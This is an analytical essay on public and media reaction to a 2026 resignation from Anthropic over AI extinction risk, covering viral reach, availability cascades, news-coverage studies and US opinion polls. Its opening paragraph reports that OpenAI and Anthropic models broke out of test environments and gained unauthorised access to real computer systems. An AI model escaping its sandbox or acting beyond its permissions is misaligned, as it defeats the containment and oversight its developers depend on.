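Two incidents then made one of the old fears more concrete. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced during the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added safeguards. In July, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies,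 including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Daily Wire puts the number at roughly 1,300 and describes the letter as a plea for a compulsory speed limit, which is a stronger demand than asking for tools.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there and more than two years at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before that the world was unprepared.

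Three employees who had stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Fortune (2026) quotes his statement that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10 per cent within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

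Television programmes competed to interview Coxon. On the BBC's *Newsnight* the following evening, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI, President Trump said he had none.

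Hubinger's figure was routine among researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes the shock to a difference in how researchers and the public understand such numbers. Researchers can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people hear it as they would a safety engineer's warning before take-off that one plane in ten will crash.

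### Three resignations compared

Others had left leading AI companies with public warnings before Coxon, so the size of the response to his post is puzzling. Lichtenberg compares the post with two earlier ones. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril".

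| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 110 million within days |
| Warning | Safety comes second to products | The world is in peril | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Public opinion of data centres | Hardly an issue | Turning hostile | Mostly hostile |
| After the escapes of summer 2026? | No | No | Yes |

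These figures are approximate. Coxon's total was still rising when journalists wrote about it, and Forlini (2026) reports over 150 million views by 10 September. Sharma's total covers only two days. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and one person can add several. Huamani's report that the posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight therefore confuses views with people. Even so, the gap between the two totals is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

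One explanation is that colleagues confirmed what Coxon said. A person who resigns may have a grievance, but Hubinger and Marks had strong reason to keep quiet because their employer was about to sell shares to the public. According to Axios, Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". That support came on the night of the resignation, so nobody can tell how far the original post would have spread without it.

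Another explanation is that AI had become more powerful and had visibly misbehaved. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that AI researchers' warnings had for years gained little attention outside a small community. In Lambert's account, the public became more receptive during 2026 because OpenAI's models escaped and AI produced results such as one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Lambert does not share the researchers' concern, and considers human extinction too improbable to be worth discussing.

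Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Three organisations that track opinion found that Americans, previously evenly split on data centres, turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. People who already resented AI companies over their power bills had a reason to share a post that accused those companies of something worse, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

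### How an availability cascade works

The fourth explanation is an availability cascade, which can happen without any change in the world. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the process in 1999.

The process begins when someone makes a striking claim about a danger that few people can judge for themselves. Some who hear it repeat it. Others then come across it several times in a week, and they rate the danger as more likely because examples come easily to mind. They also notice that many other people seem convinced, and take this as evidence for the claim. Once worry is the respectable view, a politician or columnist who doubts the claim risks looking callous or ignorant, so some doubters keep quiet and others profess more alarm than they feel. Journalists see that the public cares and write more stories, and the cycle repeats with more concern than before.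 Campaigners who understand the process can start it deliberately.

Taking other people's belief as evidence can mislead even careful people. Suppose that everyone who hears a claim looks into it a little and judges it correctly two times in three. The first two people each go by their own inquiry and announce that the claim is true. The third privately concludes that it is false, but counts two judgments against one and agrees with the others. The fourth, if they understand what the third did, learns nothing from the third's agreement and is in the same position. A million people may then endorse the claim on the basis of only two people's inquiries. If the claim is false, the chance that those first two were both wrong is one in nine.

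A cascade can therefore spread a true warning just as well as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is not evidence of whether he was right. In a cascade, a post's reach also depends on small accidents, such as which large accounts shared it in its first hour. There is some sign that coverage of Coxon's post led to more coverage. *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a Fox News media column about the coverage, complained that "the sheer volume of coverage has fueled the sense of an impending crisis".

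### Why three cases cannot settle it

Everything on this list favoured Coxon more than Leike. By September 2026 AI was stronger, data centres were less popular, models had escaped and colleagues were ready to speak. Because all the supposed causes were present together and the effect occurred only once, any one of them could have produced it, or it could have taken all of them. Coxon's wording was also far blunter than that of the other two, and he had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, on the same day, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within the same fortnight.

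Sharma's post in February 2026 drew about a sixth as many views as Leike's in May 2024, though partly because Sharma's views were counted over a shorter period. AI improved enormously between the two posts, so the difference fits poorly with any theory that the public is becoming steadily more receptive to warnings.

Two cases from outside the comparison make simple answers even less likely. *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026) reports that *Something Big Is Happening*, an AI investor's post about the speed of AI progress, got well over 100 million views in the month Sharma resigned. Alarm about AI could therefore reach a vast audience before any model had escaped and without an insider to confirm it. Hundreds of insiders, some of them very senior, signed the July staff letter just after an escape, when the public had already turned against data centres, yet by Lichtenberg's account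 the political response was much weaker than in September. This may be entirely because a letter is not a personal story, or it may just have been bad luck.

Lichtenberg picked earlier cases because they resembled one that had already gone viral, which is a poor way to find out what makes a warning spread. A better study would gather every public resignation over safety since 2023, including those that nobody noticed, and record their reach after the same number of days. This would add several cases. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* mentions Alex Turner, who said after Coxon's post that he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns. Eight days after the post, *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026), published on a website better known for sport, reported a similar warning from Bilal Chughtai.

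### The charge of marketing

Many people thought the alarm was a sales technique. Calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, had earlier described Anthropic's safety alerts as a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic". He now wanted the government to halt the offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire concluded that Coxon had joined the company in order to quit, calling it suspicious that someone so new had left with an exclusive in a national newspaper.

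In response, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares become theirs, and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain a little if fear makes all AI companies look more valuable. But he had accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, which seems unlikely to help his investment.

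Two writers who reject predictions of extinction also defended Coxon's sincerity. Lambert thinks that Coxon probably asked safety campaigners to share the post, calls this normal practice, and sees "opportunistic media coordination" by people who had no idea how far it would spread. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains of lies about Coxon's career. Marcus also argues that, after three years in the two companies, Coxon could testify to what people there were thinking but had no special authority on whether they are right. Marcus thinks journalists too rarely made this distinction.

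Coxon's lost shares do not answer the broader charge against the industry. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have for years cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so that journalists defer to them even about the end of the world. Ball does not call Coxon a fraud. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is harsher and accuses the industry of having "convinced the press to hyperventilate". Such criticism describes how reporters chose their experts better than it explains where the idea of existential risk came from, because I. J. Good and Bostrom had set out the argument when there was no product to sell. The companies also did not obviously profit from September's publicity, which brought them proposals for bans, treaties and a frozen share offering.

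### What counts of news coverage have found

A few viral posts are weak evidence about news coverage overall. Three studies have counted coverage systematically, though none extends beyond October 2024.

The most detailed study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), covers the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The researchers used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news websites that charge no subscription (eight American, five British and five Indian). After removing duplicates, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in the abstract. Coverage was already growing before the release. They cite a study of news from 1991 to 2018 in which about 40 per cent of mentions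 of AI came in the final year.

The researchers ran a program over all 49,120 sentences in the articles that mentioned AI. The program labels the "semantic frames" in a sentence, the kinds of situation that its words evoke. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, for example, "warn" evokes a frame called *Warning*, with the artists as its speaker. The researchers then chose by hand the frames related to danger, including risk, crime, weapons and deception. These made up 1.76 per cent of all frames before ChatGPT and 2.19 per cent afterwards.

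That is a relative increase of about a quarter, much smaller than the growth in the number of articles. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Given the monthly totals, the sample contained about 50 such articles a month before the release and nearly 380 a month after it, mostly because coverage of AI grew overall.

Automated frame counts do not show whether AI is the danger or the remedy, so two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent on one reader's count and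 from 16 to 30.5 per cent on the other's. This category would include extinction, but also vague remarks about "the dangers of AI". Google may also favour recent articles in its results, which would exaggerate the growth.

Bruinsma and colleagues did separate existential dangers from others, but on a much smaller scale. They searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 and found 318 that mentioned AI, 74 of which were actually about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the 74 pieces among themselves and classified the core of each argument as a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk. The team had also tried using a language model for this but found it unreliable.

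The readers put 31 pieces in the short-term group, 11 in the long-term group and 32 in neither. Both kinds of warning became more frequent from January 2023, but articles on short-term risks increased much more. No politicians, campaigning organisations or academic computer scientists wrote any of the 11 long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them. With so few articles, one person's output can look like a national trend. The figures also cover only opinion pieces that Swedish editors accepted, and their reporters' coverage may have differed.

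*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares coverage of AI's harms by news outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers searched a database of world news for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and could retrieve 31,252 of them, all in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful effects, which gave 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. It then sorted each harm into one of seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Compared with the researchers' own sorting of 300 harms, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

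Economic, social and environmental harms were the largest category in the United States (37.3 per cent of articles) and South Africa (44.6 per cent). In Britain and Australia, deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, came slightly ahead, at about 38 per cent in each. Extinction belongs to a category for unsafe and faulty AI systems, which appeared most often in Israel (21.4 per cent) and the United States (20 per cent). That category also includes problems such as a chatbot giving careless answers, so these figures do not show how many articles discussed extinction.

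Within this category, articles from left-leaning American outlets tended to describe systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while those from right-leaning outlets concentrated on loss of control and extinction. Allaham and colleagues based this contrast on examples, not a count. They also pooled almost three years of articles, so their study cannot show whether extinction was becoming more prominent.

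According to these counts, news organisations published far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, and a somewhat larger share of that coverage was about danger, mostly of familiar kinds. Coverage of extinction also rose, at least in Sweden, but from almost nothing. Nobody has yet counted the coverage of 2026 in the same way, and the results might differ.

### Searches, and the autumn of 2026

Online searches ought to measure public curiosity more directly. The usual source, Google Trends, reports relative search interest rather than the number of searches. It takes a sample, calculates the share of all searches in a given place and period that contained the chosen term, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart equals 100.

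Suppose 1,000 of 10 million searches in January are for "AI extinction", and 3,000 of 15 million in February. The number has tripled, but the share has only doubled, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, so the chart shows 50 for January and 100 for February. In March a famous researcher resigns, and the share rises to one in 100. The chart now shows 100 for March, 2 for February and 1 for January, though the searches made in January and February have not changed. A value of 100 means only that the share was at its highest within the chart, and that share could still be very small.

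Such charts are easy to overinterpret. Ryazanov and colleagues wrote that after ChatGPT's launch public interest reached levels "several orders of magnitude" above those of the year before. Google rounds its index to whole numbers from 0 to 100, so it can hardly show a difference of more than two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. Their chart also included the search term "ChatGPT", which almost nobody could have searched for before the product existed.

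Google's index of searches for "AI" jumped between June and August 2025 to its highest value in five years, and the cause is still unclear. *AI 2027* had come out in April, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book did not appear until September. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, too late to have started a rise in June. Perhaps people had begun to type "AI" whenever they wanted a chatbot, or perhaps automated searches or a change in Google's methods inflated the figures. The index also counts searches by people worried about human survival together with searches by people who want help with a cover letter, so a rise may not reflect growing concern about existential risk.

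No one has yet published a systematic count of news coverage or searches for the autumn of 2026, so whether attention stayed at its September peak is a matter of judgment. The headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* give some idea of how the story changed. On 15 September the lead item was Coxon's resignation. Two weeks later it was a dialogue between the United States and China, and then came an agreement between six AI companies and the White House, fears about cyberattacks, the success of candidates who favoured regulation in the American midterm elections, and, on 24 November, accusations of recklessness as Anthropic sold its shares. Because the newsletter covers AI safety regardless of public interest, these headlines are little evidence of how many people were still paying attention, but they do suggest that the subject had moved from one man's warning into ordinary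 politics.

General publications were still covering the subject too. Ball's essay came out on 7 October, a month after the resignation, and the AI Now Institute's *Press* page lists a WIRED article from 10 November, *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot*, in which ten experts described what they considered the real nightmares. Both pieces were reactions against the alarm, and such reactions keep a subject in the news. But the frenzy had probably passed, since Ball was already writing of the "recent frenzied debate".

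## Opinion polls: concern, awareness and priority

In June 2026, 6 per cent of American voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. In September, 73 per cent of American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most of that difference comes from asking different questions, though a month of heavy news coverage may also have contributed. Unlike headlines and search data, polls can show how many people are worried, but they are a good guide to change only when pollsters ask the same question several times.

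### A question repeated since 2023

The longest such series on extinction comes from YouGov. In early April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent.

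These people had just answered two other questions about AI. One was about whether it would overtake human intelligence, and the other quoted the open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made them anxious. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens within days. The new poll began with a question about the end of humanity from any cause, left the question about the pause until later and listed AI beside eight other possible causes. Respondents could also call extinction by AI impossible, and 10 per cent did. The total was again 46 per cent, so the earlier questions seem to have made little difference.

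Concern then declined. It was 43 per cent in November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023), 39 per cent the following March (YouGov, 2024) and 36 per cent at the end of 2024, the lowest figure in the series. It had hardly changed by March 2025, but rose to 43 per cent that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45 per cent the next spring (YouGov, 2026).

Percentage of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race, and percentage who expected AI's effects on society to be negative:

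| Dates | People asked | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Expected negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19 | 46 | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18 | 46 | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18 | 43 | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15 | 39 | 42 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | 36 | 34 |
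| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14 | 37 | 40 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16 | 43 | 47 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18 | 45 | 46 |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points and then returned to its starting level over three years of rapid progress in AI. The low point fits the quieter period in the news. The recovery is harder to attribute to any warning, because most of it had happened by June 2025, more than a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI 2027* had come out that April, but probably too few Americans read it to move a national poll.

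The last column of the table suggests another explanation, which is that many people may treat the extinction question as a chance to express how they feel about AI in general. In the five polls that included both questions, fear of extinction rose and fell roughly with the share of people who expected AI to be bad for society. But this cannot fully explain the answers. Regular users of AI tools tend to be much more positive than other people about what AI will do to society, yet in April 2023 YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were worried about extinction, against 37 per cent of those who never did.

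### How much of the change is chance

Two polls will differ even if nobody changes their mind, because each reaches a different thousand people. If a fraction *p* of the population holds some view and a pollster picks *n* people at random, the result will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in 95 per cent of such polls. This margin is widest when *p* is one half, where it is 2.96 percentage points for the 1,099 people in the spring 2026 poll.

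YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for that poll. The margin would be 2.96 points if every response counted equally, but YouGov weights the responses because the people who respond do not mirror the population. The weights averaged 1 but ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person could count nearly a hundred times as much as another. Uneven weights widen the margin, as a smaller sample would, by a factor of about √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. In this poll *s* was 0.809, which gives a factor of 1.29 and raises the margin from 2.96 to 3.8 points.

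YouGov reported an increase from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and errors in both affect the difference between them, so the margin for that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A six-point rise only just exceeds this, and the unrounded results could have been 37.4 and 42.6, a rise of only 5.2 points. The rise was probably real, because the next poll found a similar level, but the two polls alone are weak evidence for it. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is too large to be due to chance, while the one-point difference between April 2023 and spring 2026 is much too small to indicate a change.

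These margins cover only the chance involved in sampling. YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to answer surveys, and they may be unusually comfortable with computers. Weighting the sample by age, education and past votes corrects for those characteristics but not for comfort with computers. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI, avoided this problem in a survey that March by using a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so that nobody can volunteer. A constant bias would shift every figure in the table by a similar amount and leave the trend intact. Two of the polls also covered all adults and the rest only citizens, though the matching results of April 2023 suggest that this matters little.

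### Other pollsters, other curves

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, shows a similar dip on a different question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The news site Semafor reported the 2026 figure in July, so September's warnings could not have affected it.

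The total has stayed steady, but the share of adults under 30 who hold this view rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026, so older adults must on average have become less negative. In 2023, young adults were less likely than others to think AI did more harm than good, yet YouGov found them twice as likely as people over 65 to worry that it would end humanity (60 per cent against 30). They were also more worried about extinction in general, which 30 per cent of them thought at least somewhat likely within ten years.

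Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" group was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it had reached 52 per cent. It was 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026.

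Pew's series shows a single jump, in the first half of 2023, and no dip. Its question does not mention extinction, and someone who loses both fear and enthusiasm may give the same answer as before, so it could easily miss the changes seen in the other two series. But it does include a measurement from before the jump. YouGov's extinction series begins in April 2023, after GPT-4 and the open letter, so it may have started just too late to record the largest rise in concern. If so, the 46 per cent to which it returned was already elevated.

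### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about human survival in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development to slow down but not stop.

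Much of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45 per cent in spring and Quinnipiac's later 73 per cent is due to differences between the polls rather than a rise in concern. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which includes threats that never lead to extinction. Eighteen per cent of YouGov's respondents also chose "not sure", while only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54 per cent.

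A loosely worded question had found about as many worried people three years earlier. In a YouGov survey of registered voters in August 2023, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a report by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023). On their own, that result and Quinnipiac's would suggest that nothing had changed.

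Public opinion probably did change in September, but it is hard to say by how much. YouGov's headline that month was *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. But when Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53 per cent said it would, little changed from March despite the television coverage in between. The warnings may have made people more worried about a remote catastrophe without changing their opinion of the AI they already use.

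Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the same series of warnings, but about AI's general impact rather than extinction. Coleman and colleagues' Chinese respondents gave higher odds of extinction than Americans did, but the estimates covered all causes, not just AI. This is too little evidence to assume that the American pattern holds elsewhere, and it is unclear whether September's rise lasted through the autumn even in the United States.

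### How questions create worry

Most people have never had reason to decide how concerned they are about extinction from AI. Being asked about it suggests that the danger is worth considering, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer that sounds sensible. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to go along with the view suggested by a question. People who do this are not necessarily being dishonest, since they may form the opinion on the spot.

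The second YouGov poll of April 2023 shows how much this can matter. Before naming any cause, it asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. It then went through the nine possible causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | At least somewhat concerned that it will end humanity (%) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 |
| World war | 66 |
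| Pandemic | 53 |
| Climate change | 52 |
| AI | 46 |
| Act of God | 42 |
| Asteroid impact | 37 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 |

These answers are inconsistent if taken literally. Concern about human extinction from any cause should be at least as high as concern about extinction from nuclear weapons, yet 66 per cent of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons and only 43 per cent about extinction in general. YouGov identified this as the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific, easily pictured event seems more likely than the broader category that contains it. Naming nuclear weapons as the cause raised concern by 23 points, while naming AI raised it by three. One in ten respondents was concerned about all nine causes, including aliens.

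The same thing may have happened again in early 2026, when YouGov found 41 per cent concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, compared with 45 per cent concerned about AI that spring. The difference is small and could be chance, but everyone who fears AI should also have said yes to "a technology", as should anyone who fears engineered viruses or nuclear weapons.

Asking about likelihood instead of concern does not solve the problem. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in late October 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later another pollster, discussed below, found that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. It is hard to believe that half of these people changed their minds while concern held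 steady in YouGov's series, or that in 2025 more Americans expected AI to destroy humanity than were even somewhat concerned about it. People can use "somewhat likely" for a wide range of probabilities, and when the event is the death of everyone, they might well apply it even to a 5 per cent chance, the median American estimate in Coleman and colleagues' research.

"Concerned about the possibility" is also imprecise. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill us may say they are very concerned, and so may someone who thinks it almost certainly won't but that it would be dreadful if it did.

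The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good and 34 per cent thought the reverse. Gallup's figures for a similar question were 39 and 9 per cent, largely because it also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose. Gallup had also asked in 2025 whether AI was a major threat or simply the next technology, a format in which a tendency to agree with statements would not favour either answer. Gallup concluded that Americans "may not be convinced that AI poses a threat to humanity".

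Some changes of wording have little effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent with the fears expressed in the open letter, and 60 per cent with those fears and the critics' reply. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. Support for the open-letter version had been 69 per cent days earlier, in the larger poll. Either the letter was fresher in people's minds then, or the surrounding questions mattered more than the wording.

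The polls can still show changes in concern over time. Wording effects distort the level of concern, but they should distort it by a similar amount each time if the wording stays the same. These effects are a good reason to ignore any single headline percentage, including the alarming ones.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, fear of extinction from AI differed little by political affiliation. Among the registered voters in WIOD's report, the gap between the parties was three points, with Republicans more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026, the shares were 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives.

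The figure rose 19 points among liberals and did not change among conservatives. If roughly a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal and the figure for moderates did not change, this would raise the national figure by about five points, to around 50 per cent. That would be the highest level in the series, by a small margin.

Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans before the warnings of September. When YouGov asked early in the year about "a technology" ending humanity, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. The size of the gap varies with the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The gap was smaller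 in the Politico poll reported by Landymore, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

The division may be partly due to who has been giving the warnings. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. President Trump's professed lack of concern may be another reason, since partisans often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust.

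Gallup found, however, that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop in any political group. In the first round of the Engagious research, people supported all six policies tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A conservative can want a "kill switch" for AI systems, an idea the firm later tested, without believing that AI will end the human race. Politicians who want regulation may therefore be able to find Republican votes for it without convincing people that AI threatens human extinction.

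The parties differ more over what to do. According to Landymore, 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, while 28 per cent of Harris voters and 40 per cent of Trump voters wanted to keep building it for its benefits.

### What comes to mind unprompted

An open-ended question avoids most of these problems because it does not suggest an answer. Asked what might cause human extinction, 7 per cent of Americans reportedly named AI in December 2022, and 12, 15 and 24 per cent did so in later surveys. A British survey found 9 per cent. These figures warrant more caution than YouGov's series because, without the exact questions and samples, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase is real.

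The levels are at least plausible, because other dangers come to mind first even when people can choose from a list. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55 per cent, followed by climate change at 34 and a pandemic at 26. Someone who has to answer without a list will often name nuclear war and stop there.

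If the increase is roughly right, awareness has more than tripled while prompted concern has ended up where it began. In April 2023, many of the 46 per cent may have been agreeing with an idea they were hearing for the first time. By 2026, more of those who agreed would have heard it before the poll. Concern would then be better established but no more common, and better-established opinions are more likely to affect what people do. To test this, a pollster would need to ask the same people the open-ended question and then the prompted one, and repeat this every year.

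### Worried, but about other things first

People tend to be less concerned about extinction from AI than about other harms it might cause. In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked about 15 more familiar harms. Sixty-three per cent of people were very concerned about deepfakes, 54 per cent about privacy and 45 per cent about jobs. The reinforcement of social biases caused the least concern of the 15, but 37 per cent were still very concerned about it, about twice the 18 per cent who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

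Those questions all measure worry about AI alone, and a stricter test is to ask people to rank AI against other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports such a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent ranked AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction from AI was probable but did not rank AI in their top two.

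Simple subtraction gives the rest of the picture (percentages of all voters):

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 per cent of the voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity (2 out of 27) ranked AI among their top issues, compared with about 5 per cent of other voters (4 out of 73). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a political priority. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction, and were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or children's homework.

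"Don't care" is a harsh way to describe the 25 per cent. Respondents could choose only two issues, and a voter who cannot pay the rent would understandably put that first. Some may also have been thinking of an extinction centuries away. Still, a person who firmly believed that AI would probably kill everyone within their lifetime would surely rank it above the price of petrol. So few people did this that many of the 27 per cent probably do not hold the belief firmly. Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys likewise gave extinction a much lower priority when the surveys named alternatives.

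Voters do not seem to think the government is powerless either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by saying this, and a politician cannot tell from the poll whether anyone would be angry if the standards were never introduced.

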